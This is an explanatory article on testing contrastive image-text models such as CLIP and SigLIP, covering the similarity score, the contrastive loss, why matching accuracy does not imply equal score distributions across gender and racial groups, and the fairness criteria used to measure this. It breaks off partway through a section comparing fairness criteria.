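# Image-text similarity and demographic bias: how to test a contrastively trained model for both, and why passing one test does not mean passing the other

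## What a similarity score is and the two things asked of it

Contrastive image-text models are neural networks that turn pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers), so that a picture's vector lies close to those of the sentences that describe it. People use them to search photo collections by typed description, sort images into categories without training a new classifier, and grade the output of image generators. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Such models have since become the mainstream way to extract meaning from images, according to *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google DeepMind's version.

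All of these uses rely on the similarity score, a single number for each pair of picture and text. The scores can accurately reflect what pictures contain and still tend to be higher for men than for women, or for one racial group than for another, on a text such as "a photo of a good person".

### How CLIP computes a score

Earlier image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from pictures that people had labelled by hand. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replaced the labels with text that already accompanied pictures on the internet. They collected 400 million image-text pairs, using 500,000 search terms and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each, and jointly trained two networks on them, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection to a shared space, so both produce vectors with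 the same number of entries (512 in the ViT-B/32 version).

CLIP rescales every vector to length 1. If $v$ is the vector of image $I$ and $c$ the vector of text $T$, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\|v\|\,\|c\|}$$

With unit vectors the denominator is 1, so the score is the sum of the products of matching entries. A cosine can lie between −1 and 1, but CLIP's scores occupy a much narrower band. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to grade machine-written captions, reports no negative values and scores generally between roughly 0 and 0.4. So 0.30 is a high score, and a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

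Contrastive pretraining means adjusting the two encoders so that true image-text pairs score higher than mismatched ones. At each step CLIP takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in the original training), scores every image against every text, and arranges the results in an $N\times N$ matrix. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The other $N^2-N$ entries, about a billion of them, are pairings that did not occur in the batch. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with text $j$, the loss that training drives down is

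$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is a softmax along a row of the matrix. It converts the scores of image $i$ with all the texts into probabilities and gives the probability of the correct text. The second fraction does the same down a column, using the scores of text $i$ with all the images. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is a cross-entropy, and it is symmetric because it treats rows and columns alike.

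The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in score affects the softmax probabilities. Suppose that in a batch of ten, every true pair scores 0.30 and every other pair scores 0.20. At $\tau=0.07$, where Radford and colleagues started, the right text gets a probability of only about 32%. At $\tau=0.01$, the lowest value they allowed, it gets 99.96%. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training along with its other parameters, which is how it can make very confident choices from such a narrow range of cosines.

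The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 0.05 to every entry in the matrix would multiply each numerator and denominator by the same factor and leave the loss unchanged. A score of 0.25 therefore means little until it is compared with the scores of other texts for the same image, or of other images for the same text.

Later models vary this recipe. SigLIP, the Google family that SigLIP 2 extends, keeps the two encoders and the comparison of their vectors, but it drops the softmax and classifies each cell of the matrix separately as a match or non-match.

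### Search and zero-shot classification

An image search system encodes a text query, scores every image in the collection against it and returns the images from highest to lowest score. This amounts to sorting one column of a score matrix.

Zero-shot classification compares the scores of different texts for one image, along a row. To sort animal photographs, a user writes one text per category ("A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat."), and each image gets the label whose text scores highest. It is called zero-shot because the model gets no training examples for the task. Radford and colleagues point out that every pretraining step resembles such a task, with 32,768 classes and one example of each. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 mostly everyday categories. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled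 ImageNet pictures, though CLIP used none of those pictures.

A user can type any text, and the software will produce a ranking or a label for "a photo of a criminal" just as it does for "a photo of a cat".

Some systems also use the score directly as a grade. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited the reward models that developers use to filter, tune and evaluate image generators. CLIP is one of these models, and at least two of the others, PickScore and HPS, are CLIP models further trained on human preferences. Any patterns in the scores that images of people receive can carry over into these pipelines.

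### The two conditions

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) distinguish two requirements for a similarity score. They consider a set of images $I$, each with a label $A$ for a protected attribute such as perceived gender or race, and a set of texts $T$.

Their first condition is that semantically similar image-text pairs score highly. Only differences between scores are informative, so "highly" has to mean higher than mismatched pairs. We call this property semantic alignment.

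The second condition concerns neutral queries, meaning texts that the tester has decided should be unrelated to any protected attribute. For such a query, the scores should be distributed alike in every group. Written as an equality, for every neutral query $T$, every pair of groups $a$ and $b$, and every value $x$:

$$P\big(s(I,T)\le x \mid A=a\big)=P\big(s(I,T)\le x \mid A=b\big)$$

We call this score parity. Berg and colleagues ask for "similar" distributions rather than identical ones, so equality is an ideal, and the useful measure in practice is how far a model departs from it.

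The equality applies to the whole distribution of scores, so equal averages are not enough. Suppose men's and women's scores on some query both average 0.24, but the men's are more spread out. Men would then be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Equality at every $x$ rules this out, because the same share of each group then lies above any cut-off a user picks. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, write the corresponding requirement for subjective labels as $P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=z_1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=z_2)$, where $\hat Y=1$ means receiving the label and $Z$ is the group. They also tested the weaker property of equal mean scores across groups on a given query. Of the several repairs they tried on CLIP, only one left statistically insignificant differences for most queries.

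Score parity also has to hold for each query separately. If a model scores images of men higher for "a smart person" and images of women higher for "a kind person", it fails parity on both queries, even though the average difference across the two could be near zero.

The condition does not apply to texts with real demographic content. For the query "19th century dockworker", Berg and colleagues expect more men in the results and consider that association legitimate. Someone has to decide which queries are neutral before any measurement starts, and that decision is normative and is not determined by the mathematics.

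Berg and colleagues describe current pretrained models as meeting the first condition and failing the second. This may seem odd, since one might expect a model that is good at matching text to pictures to be reasonably good at matching "a smart person" equally well to pictures of people of any gender.

### Ten portraits

A small example shows why the expectation fails. It has ten portraits, five of men and five of women, each with a caption describing clothes, pose and background. Every portrait scores 0.30 with its own caption and at most 0.20 with any other caption.

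The standard measure of search quality is Recall@k, the share of queries whose true match is among the k highest-scoring results. When each caption is used as a query, its own portrait scores 0.30 and the others score 0.20 or less, so Recall@1 is 100% and semantic alignment is perfect by this measure.

Now search the same ten portraits for "a smart person", and suppose the scores are these:

| | Scores for "a smart person" | Mean |
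|---|---|---|
| Five men | 0.254, 0.252, 0.250, 0.249, 0.247 | 0.250 |
| Five women | 0.224, 0.222, 0.221, 0.219, 0.217 | 0.221 |

The top five results are all men, and any cut-off between 0.224 and 0.247 includes every man and no woman. Score parity fails about as badly as it can. Recall@1 is still 100%, because "a smart person" is not the caption of any image and so was not used to calculate it.

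It is easy to build a set of vectors that produces these numbers. The ten portraits get mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and one spare direction is perpendicular to all of them. Each caption's vector is 0.30 times its portrait's vector, plus enough of the spare direction to make its length 1, so it scores 0.30 with its own portrait and 0 with the rest. The vector for "a smart person" is the sum of the ten portrait vectors, each multiplied by the score that portrait should receive, plus enough of the spare direction to make its length 1. This works whenever the squares of the ten scores add up to less than 1, and here they add up to about 0.56. Eleven dimensions are enough, and CLIP has hundreds. The captions' vectors therefore do not constrain where the vector for "a smart person" points.

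Conversely, a model can satisfy score parity and still fail to match images with text. If a model gives every image a score of 0.25 with every text, the score distributions for men and women are identical on any query, so score parity holds exactly. But a search returns the portraits in arbitrary order, with a one-in-ten chance of the right one coming first, and a classifier with 1,000 categories would be right about once in a thousand tries. Berg and colleagues warn that training a model only to hide group membership in its scores can lead to this kind of collapse, and their own method adds a second training objective to guard against it.

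The geometry also allows alignment and parity together, at least in a case this small. If the captions stay as they were and the five women have the same five scores for "a smart person" as the five men, the squares sum to about 0.63, so the construction still works. Recall@1 stays at 100%, the two distributions are identical, and the top four results are two men and two women.

### The same pattern in real models

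The example is exaggerated, because its two groups do not overlap and 0.03 is a large gap. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) compared CLIP's mean scores for Google search images of men and of women across 100 occupations and found an average absolute difference of 0.011. But a small shift between overlapping groups can still skew a ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. The imbalance tends to be greatest at the top, which is the part users look at.

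Measurements show that a model can match images to text well and still produce skewed rankings. Berg and colleagues found that CLIP's ViT-B/16 model achieved a Recall@5 of 86.1% on a 1,000-image test set from Flickr. They then used the model to rank faces from FairFace, a dataset built to balance gender, race and age, by their similarity to texts about character and ability, such as "smart" or "lawful". The model scored 0.233 on MaxSkew, which measures over-representation near the top of a ranking and is zero when every group holds its desired share. If the desired share is half, a score of 0.233 corresponds to one gender filling roughly 63% of the top thousand places. For "A photo of a smart person", the five highest-ranked faces were heavily skewed towards men.

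Wang and colleagues replaced the gendered words in photo captions with neutral ones, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". On the Flickr30K photo collection, CLIP's Recall@10 was 93.6%, and men made up about 68% of the top-ten pictures that showed only men or only women. For "a person is cooking", two of the ten results showed women. This is weaker evidence against score parity than it looks because, as Ali and colleagues object, the measurement doesn't account for how many men and women the collection contains. A model with perfect parity would return mostly men from a collection of mostly men. They also note that averaging signed differences over queries understates the bias, because queries that favor men cancel out queries that favor women.

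Matched images avoid the problem of unequal numbers. Abdel Magid and colleagues used sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, and ranked the pictures within each set by score. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black subjects lowest among the racial groups. The composition of the collection cannot explain that ordering, because the rest of the scene is roughly the same within each set.

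### Why the usual benchmarks miss the fault

For a model like CLIP, developers usually report recall on captioned photographs and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and similar collections. Both measures compare the similarity scores of matched image-text pairs with those of mismatched ones.

In a recall test, each query is the caption of one particular image, and the result depends only on whether that image ranks in the top k, not on the order of the other images. A neutral query such as "a smart person" can't be used in this test because no portrait is the correct answer. Finer tests of alignment also rely on a correct answer. Hessel and colleagues gave CLIP pairs of captions that differed in one noun, such as "motorcycle" swapped for "bicycle", and the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the score tracks content, but the test includes no comparison between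 people.

A classification benchmark such as ImageNet compares the scores of different texts for the same image, so however large it is, it cannot detect a shift that changes all of an image's scores equally. Suppose the similarity score between every picture of a man and every text rose by 0.03. Each picture's highest-scoring label would stay the same, so accuracy would not change. But on every neutral query, pictures of men would score 0.03 higher relative to pictures of women than before.

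Two models with similar benchmark accuracy can differ widely in bias, as Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 show. Tschannen and colleagues compared them at the same size and image resolution (L/16 at 256 pixels). ImageNet accuracy was 80.5% for SigLIP and 82.5% for SigLIP 2, and Recall@1 for text-to-image search over the COCO photo collection was 51.2% and 54.7%. Representation bias, here the tendency to associate pictures of random objects with one gender, was 35.5% for SigLIP and 7.3% for SigLIP 2, a roughly fivefold difference that the accuracy figures don't predict. SigLIP matched such pictures with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time. Representation bias is a different quantity from score parity, since it compares two gendered texts on a picture of an object rather than pictures of people on a neutral text.

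Accuracy can miss demographic bias even when it is measured separately for each group. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP classified gender in FairFace with more than 95% accuracy in every racial category. They then had it label 10,000 FairFace images from a list that mixed race-and-gender categories with words such as "thief", "criminal" and "animal". It put 16.5% of the male images into crime-related categories, compared with 9.8% of the female ones. It also put about 14% of the images of Black people into non-human categories, while the rate for every other racial group was below 8%. They concluded that benchmark accuracy "offers only one approximation of algorithmic fairness".

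## Why contrastive training produces alignment without parity

The failure of score parity starts with the training objective. The captions in a dataset determine exactly which scores minimize CLIP's loss. Those scores match pictures to texts very well, but they differ between groups wherever the captions do.

### The scores that minimise the loss

For an image $I$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, one row of the score matrix contains its scores with its own caption and with the captions of the $N-1$ other images. Its own caption is a random draw from $p(T\mid I)$, the distribution of captions for that image, while the others are draws from $p(T)$, the distribution of captions over the whole dataset.

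Suppose someone knew both distributions and had to pick out the true text. If it is text $k$, the probability of seeing this particular set of texts is $p(T_k\mid I)$ times the product of $p(T_j)$ over all the others. Every position is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(k\text{ is the true text})=\frac{p(T_k\mid I)\prod_{j\neq k}p(T_j)}{\sum_{m}p(T_m\mid I)\prod_{j\neq m}p(T_j)}=\frac{p(T_k\mid I)/p(T_k)}{\sum_{m}p(T_m\mid I)/p(T_m)}$$

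The last step divides the numerator and denominator by the product of all the $p(T_j)$. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals gave this derivation in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) for models that predict later parts of a recording or picture from earlier ones. They point out that the ratio $p(T\mid I)/p(T)$ doesn't depend on $N$, so the best scores are the same for any number of mismatched texts.

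CLIP's softmax has the same form, with $e^{s/\tau}$ in place of the ratio. A cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best scores satisfy

$$e^{s(I,T)/\tau}=C(I)\,\frac{p(T\mid I)}{p(T)}$$

Here $C(I)$ can be any positive number that depends only on the image, because it cancels out of the softmax. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, stress that a loss in one direction always leaves such a free factor. This freedom would be a serious problem for score parity, because a larger $C(I)$ for pictures of men would produce the shift in all scores described in the previous section.

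CLIP's loss also runs down the columns, and this removes the freedom. The same argument with images and texts swapped gives $e^{s(I,T)/\tau}=D(T)\,p(I\mid T)/p(I)$, where $D(T)$ depends only on the text. Both ratios equal $p(I,T)/(p(I)\,p(T))$, so $C(I)$ must equal $D(T)$ for every image and every text. That is possible only if both are the same constant. Taking logarithms,

$$\frac{s(I,T)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)}+\text{constant}$$

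The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if the captions were shuffled. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* that no scoring function achieves a lower value of CLIP's two-directional loss than pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

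A model with these scores has excellent semantic alignment. If a caption is so specific that it fits one image in a million, the ratio for a matching pair is a million, and its natural logarithm is 13.8. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allowed, the matching image scores 0.138 higher than an image unrelated to the caption. Uesaka and colleagues prove that the ideal scores also support a nearly optimal zero-shot classifier, provided that the texts for each category occur about as often with an image as the category itself does and otherwise carry little information about the image. Prompts such as "a photo of a dog" roughly meet these conditions. If a model's scaled scores are off by at most $\Delta$, the classifier's loss rises by at most $2\Delta$.

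### How close a real model can come

The cosine similarity $s$ lies between −1 and 1, so at temperature $\tau$, $e^{s/\tau}$ lies between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$. CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07 allows ratios up to about 1.6 million, which is not much for very specific captions. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) shows that a learnable temperature solves this, because lowering $\tau$ can make the range as wide as necessary. At 0.01 the upper bound is $e^{100}$, so in practice it hardly matters.

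The number of dimensions is a tighter limit. Uesaka and colleagues consider the table of scores for $N$ images and $N$ texts. If the vectors have $d$ entries, the table has rank at most $d+1$ even after adding the constant, so it combines at most $d+1$ independent patterns. The table of pointwise mutual information can have rank $N$. With 512 dimensions and hundreds of millions of pairs, some error is therefore very likely. Stuart and Wolf prove that with enough dimensions a two-encoder model can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as one likes, but that for some distributions too few dimensions leave an error that no encoder, however large, can remove. Their example of such a distribution uses two numbers between −1 and 1 whose relationship is a sum of two cosine waves, which takes four dimensions to represent exactly.

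Neither paper examines which patterns a model with too few dimensions fails to encode. I suspect they are the rare ones, because encoding a pattern that affects many pairs reduces the loss more. Gender is visible in a large share of pictures of people, so compression seems unlikely to remove it.

A finite batch makes the loss a poor measure of the mutual information between images and texts, but it does not change the ideal scores. Mutual information is the average pointwise mutual information over true pairs, and van den Oord and colleagues show that it is at least $\log N$ minus the loss, where $N$ is the batch size. This estimate can never exceed $\log N$, however informative the captions are. Ryu and colleagues derive a tighter limit on the estimate. When the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most about 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and about 1.93 bits with 64.

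Training is not guaranteed to find the ideal scores. Stuart and Wolf set aside finite data and optimisation, and Uesaka and colleagues note that the optimisation problem is not convex, so training can settle on a worse solution. The formula describes the target of training, and how well it describes an actual model has to be tested.

### A portrait and the word "nurse"

For two images and one text, the constant and $p(T)$ cancel:

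$$s(I_1,T)-s(I_2,T)=\tau\,\log\frac{p(T\mid I_1)}{p(T\mid I_2)}$$

An ideal image search ranks pictures by how likely each one is to have the query as its caption. Score parity holds for a query only if this probability has the same distribution in every demographic group.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of portraits of women and men, and that 1% of the portraits have the caption "nurse". Of those, 80% show women. Suppose also that a portrait reveals the person's gender and nothing else relevant. The probability of the caption is then 1.6% for a woman's portrait and 0.4% for a man's. The ratio is 4, so the gap in the logit $s/\tau$ (the input to the softmax) is $\ln 4=1.39$. At a temperature of 0.01, this is a cosine gap of 0.014.

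That is a tenth of the 0.138 gap in similarity between a specific caption's image and an unrelated one, which helps explain why it barely affects the score on a recall benchmark. It is also close to the average gap of 0.011 that Wang and colleagues measured across 100 occupations, although their pictures showed more than gender and the match may be partly coincidence.

Even such a small gap can drastically affect a ranking. In this example every woman ranks above every man, even though a fifth of the nurses are men and 98.4% of the women have some other caption. Real portraits differ in many other ways, so women and men are mixed in the ranking. If scores within each gender follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, women make up about 78% of the top tenth of the ranking and about 88% of the top hundredth, which is more than their 80% share of the nurse captions.

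Training favours this result because gender helps to match pairs. Given the text "nurse" and a large batch of portraits, a model that ignores gender can only guess which portrait matches. The average loss on that text is lower for a model with the ideal scores, by $0.8\ln 1.6+0.2\ln 0.4=0.19$. The loss has no term that would offset this gain.

If we consider only portraits with a visible uniform, the caption might have a probability of 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. The gap would then fall to $\ln 1.5=0.41$, or 0.004 in cosine. If a legible name badge stated the job, the two probabilities might be equal, and the gap would vanish. So the theory predicts the most bias where the image contains the least evidence about the query.

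Neutral queries about character are an extreme case. A face holds no reliable evidence that someone is smart or lawful, so one of the few things that can make the scores differ is a link between those words and gender in the captions. This fits the skewed FairFace rankings that Berg and colleagues found for such words.

The prediction depends on how people write captions. Visible evidence closes the gap only if captioners who see it describe women and men alike. If they tend to write "doctor" for a man in scrubs and "nurse" for a woman, showing the scrubs may leave the gap unchanged or even widen it.

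### Unequal numbers and unequal associations

In the ideal model, unequal numbers of men and women in the training data do not by themselves create a score gap. The table compares two invented datasets of 10,000 portraits, where 1% of the portraits in each dataset have the caption "a smart person".

| Dataset | Group | Portraits | With the caption | Rate | Rate divided by overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
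| Unequal numbers, equal association | Men | 7,000 | 70 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| | Women | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Equal numbers, unequal association | Men | 5,000 | 60 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| | Women | 5,000 | 40 | 0.8% | 0.8 |

If portraits again reveal only gender, the score is determined by the logarithm of the ratio in the final column. In the dataset with unequal numbers, men make up 70% of the "smart" portraits, the same as their share of all portraits, so the gap is zero. In the dataset with equal numbers, the gap is $\ln(1.2/0.8)=0.41$. Equal numbers of men and women in a dataset are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for score parity.

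This result applies to ideal scores. A real model is trained on fewer examples of the smaller group and may estimate that group's associations less accurately, so unequal group sizes can still cause harm indirectly.

### A test on LAION-400M

To check this account against a real model, researchers need to know how often each word occurs with each group in the model's training data. For a long time they had to use stand-ins, such as the share of women in an occupation's workforce. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), for example, found that CLIP's gender bias across occupations rises with the share of men who work in them. CLIP recognised male lawyers considerably better than female ones, as the account predicts, but it recognised legal secretaries of both genders accurately. The secretaries fit the account less well, since it would predict lower accuracy for men in a mostly female job, but workforce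 figures are an indirect guide to what captions contain.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues directly measured the captions and pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web used to train several openly available CLIP models. An object detector marked about 277 million people in the roughly 376 million pairs they could still download. They discarded anyone whose box was less than 30 pixels on a side, because gender labels became unreliable below that size, which left about 200 million people in 108 million images.

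Three multimodal language models sorted 3 million of the boxes by perceived gender into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The researchers kept 100,000 examples on which the models agreed (for the rarer "mixed" label, two out of three were sometimes enough) and used most of these to fine-tune a SigLIP classifier, which then labelled the whole collection. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out examples and 90–95% accurate on two other datasets. Two people checked 648 images and found no cases where it had confused men with women. Their disagreements with it were over whether a picture was unclear or mixed.

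Race and ethnicity labels are much less certain. On Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, the classifier scored 0.638 against human annotators. The annotators scored 0.654 against each other, so the categories themselves account for much of the uncertainty.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Girrbach and colleagues say that this imbalance explains why CLIP treats men as the default, but I doubt it is the whole explanation. When an ideal model compares the texts "men" and "women" on the same picture, the frequency of each text cancels, just as the frequency of each group does when the model compares pictures. A male default would have to come from associations or from ways that real models fall short of the ideal.

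Girrbach and colleagues found these associations in the dataset. For 63 words related to crime, they compared each group's share of the pictures with its usual share in the dataset. Men's share was 57% higher than usual, the share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher. The share of people perceived as White was 22% lower. If a face revealed only the perceived group, the formula would give an ideal logit gap of $\ln(3.06/0.78)=1.37$ between a face perceived as Middle Eastern and one perceived as White, almost exactly the gap in the nurse example.

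#### How well the captions predict the bias

Girrbach and colleagues used words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", to test whether such differences carry over to trained models. They kept the words that occur at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from another.

For each word they took the captions that contain it, kept the pictures showing only women or only men, and calculated the proportion showing women. This is the dataset's bias for that word. For the model's bias they compared the word's mean similarity with a set of female images $F$ and a set of male images $M$:

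$$d(c)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in F}s(x,c)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in M}s(y,c)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in F\cup M}\,s(w,c)}$$

They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the dataset's. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the line accounted for 71% of the variance when the test images came from LAION-400M, and for 57% and 64% with two other image sets. They report that the trends hold across 12 CLIP models. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to generate pictures for each word, counted the women, and found similar results (63–64%). They summarize the results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias from co-occurrence.

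This strongly supports the general account, since simple counts with no information about the model's architecture largely predict which words lean male or female. The 60–70% is the share of the variation *between words* that the line accounts for, not the share of the average gap that comes from the data. If CLIP favoured men by an equal extra amount on every word, the line would move down but the percentage would stay the same.

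CLIP shows signs of such an extra amount. It tends to lean male on words that occur about equally often with women and men. Since the dataset contains more men, an equal number of occurrences means a higher rate among women, so the ideal model should lean slightly female on these words. The theory so far does not explain the male lean, which could come from amplification during training or from incidental differences between the male and female test images.

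#### What might account for the rest

Part of the unexplained variance comes from fitting a straight line where the theory predicts a curve. If $w$ is the proportion of women for a word, the ideal gap for a portrait that reveals only gender is $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$ plus a constant. This gap increases by 0.41 when $w$ rises from 50% to 60%, but by 1.21 when $w$ rises from 85% to 95%. Girrbach and colleagues found that bias grew faster than linearly among the most male-associated words, but a cubic curve improved the fit by only one to three percentage points, so curvature accounts for only a small part of the unexplained variance.

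They consider indirect associations more promising. A word can pick up a gender association from other words that often appear beside it, even if it seldom occurs with pictures of men or women itself. A count of direct co-occurrences misses this. The optimiser and the order of the training data may also strengthen or weaken what a model learns from the captions, but they did not test this, which would require training CLIP from scratch under different conditions.

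Measurement error also lowers the fit, even without any amplification by the model. For a word with 100 usable pictures, half of them of women, the measured proportion of women has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Words with several uses add more noise. The fit was worse for the shorter word list, probably because it includes general adjectives that often describe things other than people.

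Random errors in the gender labels weaken the correlation, but systematic errors could strengthen it. The classifier that assigned the labels is itself a fine-tuned contrastive model, and the human check found that it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If it relies on the same associations as CLIP, the two will agree for reasons unrelated to transfer from the data. The check found no confusion of men with women, so I expect this effect to be small.

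The evidence has a bigger gap for the words that matter most for score parity. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated the comparison on only 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the linear fits were poor and the correlation was low but positive. Every crime word except "felony" leaned male in both the data and the model, so the direction of the bias did carry over. They attribute the weak fit to the small number of words, and it probably also matters that nearly all the crime words lean the same way. Even so, co-occurrence has predicted bias well for social roles and much less well for the character words that testers typically use as neutral queries. For race, the transfer results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people not perceived as White.

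### Are the associations part of the meaning?

The gap for "nurse" comes from the same ratio that lets the model recognise nurses. One could therefore object that the model has simply learned what the word means, including that most nurses are women, and that removing the association would make it less accurate.

The best-known basis for this objection is *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, a 2017 paper on word vectors by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. It introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Vectors trained on ordinary text reproduced harmless human associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, as well as prejudiced ones about race and gender. Both kinds came from the same statistics of word use, which do not indicate which associations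 are prejudices.

I think the objection is right about the statistics. A model trying to guess which portrait had the caption "nurse" will do worse if it ignores gender. For some queries the association is also what the user wants, as with the dockworkers in the previous section.

However, a regularity in captions is not evidence about the person pictured. In the nurse example, 16 in 1,000 women and 4 in 1,000 men had the caption. A particular woman's portrait showed nothing about her job, and she ranked above every man only because other women's portraits had the caption more often. Someone searching for nurses who takes her high score as a sign that she is one is judging her by other women's captions.

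With "a smart person", the regularity may not even be true of the group. We can check the proportion of nurses who are women against employment records, but nobody tested the intelligence of the people whose captions call them smart. Those captions reflect who gets photographed, who publishes the pictures and what they choose to write, so they could differ between men and women even if intelligence does not.

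A word's meaning does not depend entirely on its demographic associations. A model can give high scores to uniforms, wards and stethoscopes for "nurse" and give equal scores to portraits of a man and a woman that show none of these. Such a model loses some accuracy at guessing captions from gender. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the query and on what people use the score for. Berg and colleagues concede that their category of neutral queries is a simplification, and it doesn't settle which associations are legitimate.

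## Choosing the queries and the fairness criterion

Before measuring bias, a tester has to decide which texts should have scores that don't depend on demographics. Berg and colleagues started from pairs of adjectives in a psychological test of implicit associations. They dropped words that correlate with facial expressions, such as "happy", or with a protected attribute, such as "handsome", and kept words such as "lawful", "lazy" and "honest". But their list also includes "attractive", "rich" and "poor", which need different treatment because someone's grooming or clothes in a photograph can be evidence for them.

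### Four kinds of query

Some texts can't be verified from the image. A portrait doesn't show whether the woman in it is "a trustworthy person", though there may be a true answer. A picture that shows only a face also can't confirm that "this person has a degree in mathematics", another example from Berg and colleagues.

Other texts describe something that anyone can check in the picture and that is unrelated to the attribute. For example, whether a photograph shows "a person cooking" doesn't depend on the person's gender.

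A text can also have a legitimate historical or contextual link to a group. Besides the "19th century dockworker", Berg and colleagues mention 1960s civil rights marches, for which they expect an accurate search to return more people from minoritized groups.

Finally, some texts name the attribute, as "a mother" does. In their study of image search, Wang and colleagues want gender-neutral queries to return equal proportions of men and women, but they want queries that specify a gender to exclude pictures that don't match it. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of training data, points out that the simplest way to remove a gender bias is to make the model blind to gender. Such a model might no longer distinguish "father" from "mother".

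Whether a text is neutral depends on the attribute being tested. "A mother" specifies gender but not race, so a tester can reasonably check whether pictures of Black and white mothers get similar scores.

Whether a query such as "a nurse" has a right answer also depends on the images. You can see who is a nurse in a photograph of a hospital ward, but not in a cropped face. Ali and colleagues partly allow for this. Where a dataset does not record people's real professions, they expect "doctor" and "nurse" to be assigned at equal rates across groups, but they treat a search through labelled photographs of professionals as a task with right answers. However, an unlabelled photograph can still contain evidence of someone's profession, as when it shows a doctor examining a patient.

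### Four fairness criteria

The standard fairness criteria come from research on decisions such as loans and bail. They are defined in terms of a yes-or-no decision $\hat Y$, a group $A$ and, in some cases, a true answer $Y$. For a similarity score, $\hat Y=1$ can mean that a picture scores above a cut-off and so appears in the results.

For subjective labels, Ali and colleagues require **statistical parity**, also called demographic parity, which means that every group receives positive decisions at the same rate.

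*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes statistical parity as meaning that the people who receive a decision have the same demographics as the population. Score parity is statistical parity at every possible cut-off.

**Conditional statistical parity** requires equal rates only among people who are alike in certain legitimate respects. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of defendants with the same number of prior convictions, whom a court should detain at the same rate whatever their race. If $L$ stands for the legitimate factors, then for every value $l$:

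$$P(\hat Y=1\mid L=l,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid L=l,A=b)$$

**Equalized odds** uses the true answer. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require the decision to be independent of the group once the truth is known:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

This makes the true-positive rates equal across groups for $y=1$ and the false-positive rates equal for $y=0$. Hardt and colleagues call the requirement for $y=1$ alone "equal opportunity". Their definition also covers scores. If pictures with the same true answer have the same score distribution in every group, any single cut-off applied to all groups satisfies equalized odds.

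**Equal accuracy by group** requires only that the total error rate, $P(\hat Y\neq Y)$, be the same in every group. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call this overall accuracy equality and say that people seldom use it because it doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives.

### A 20-point gap without a single error

These criteria can conflict even for a perfect classifier. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 40 people in A and 20 in B have some condition. A perfect classifier flags exactly these people, so it satisfies equalized odds and equal accuracy but violates statistical parity by 20 percentage points. The table compares it with three rules that satisfy parity.

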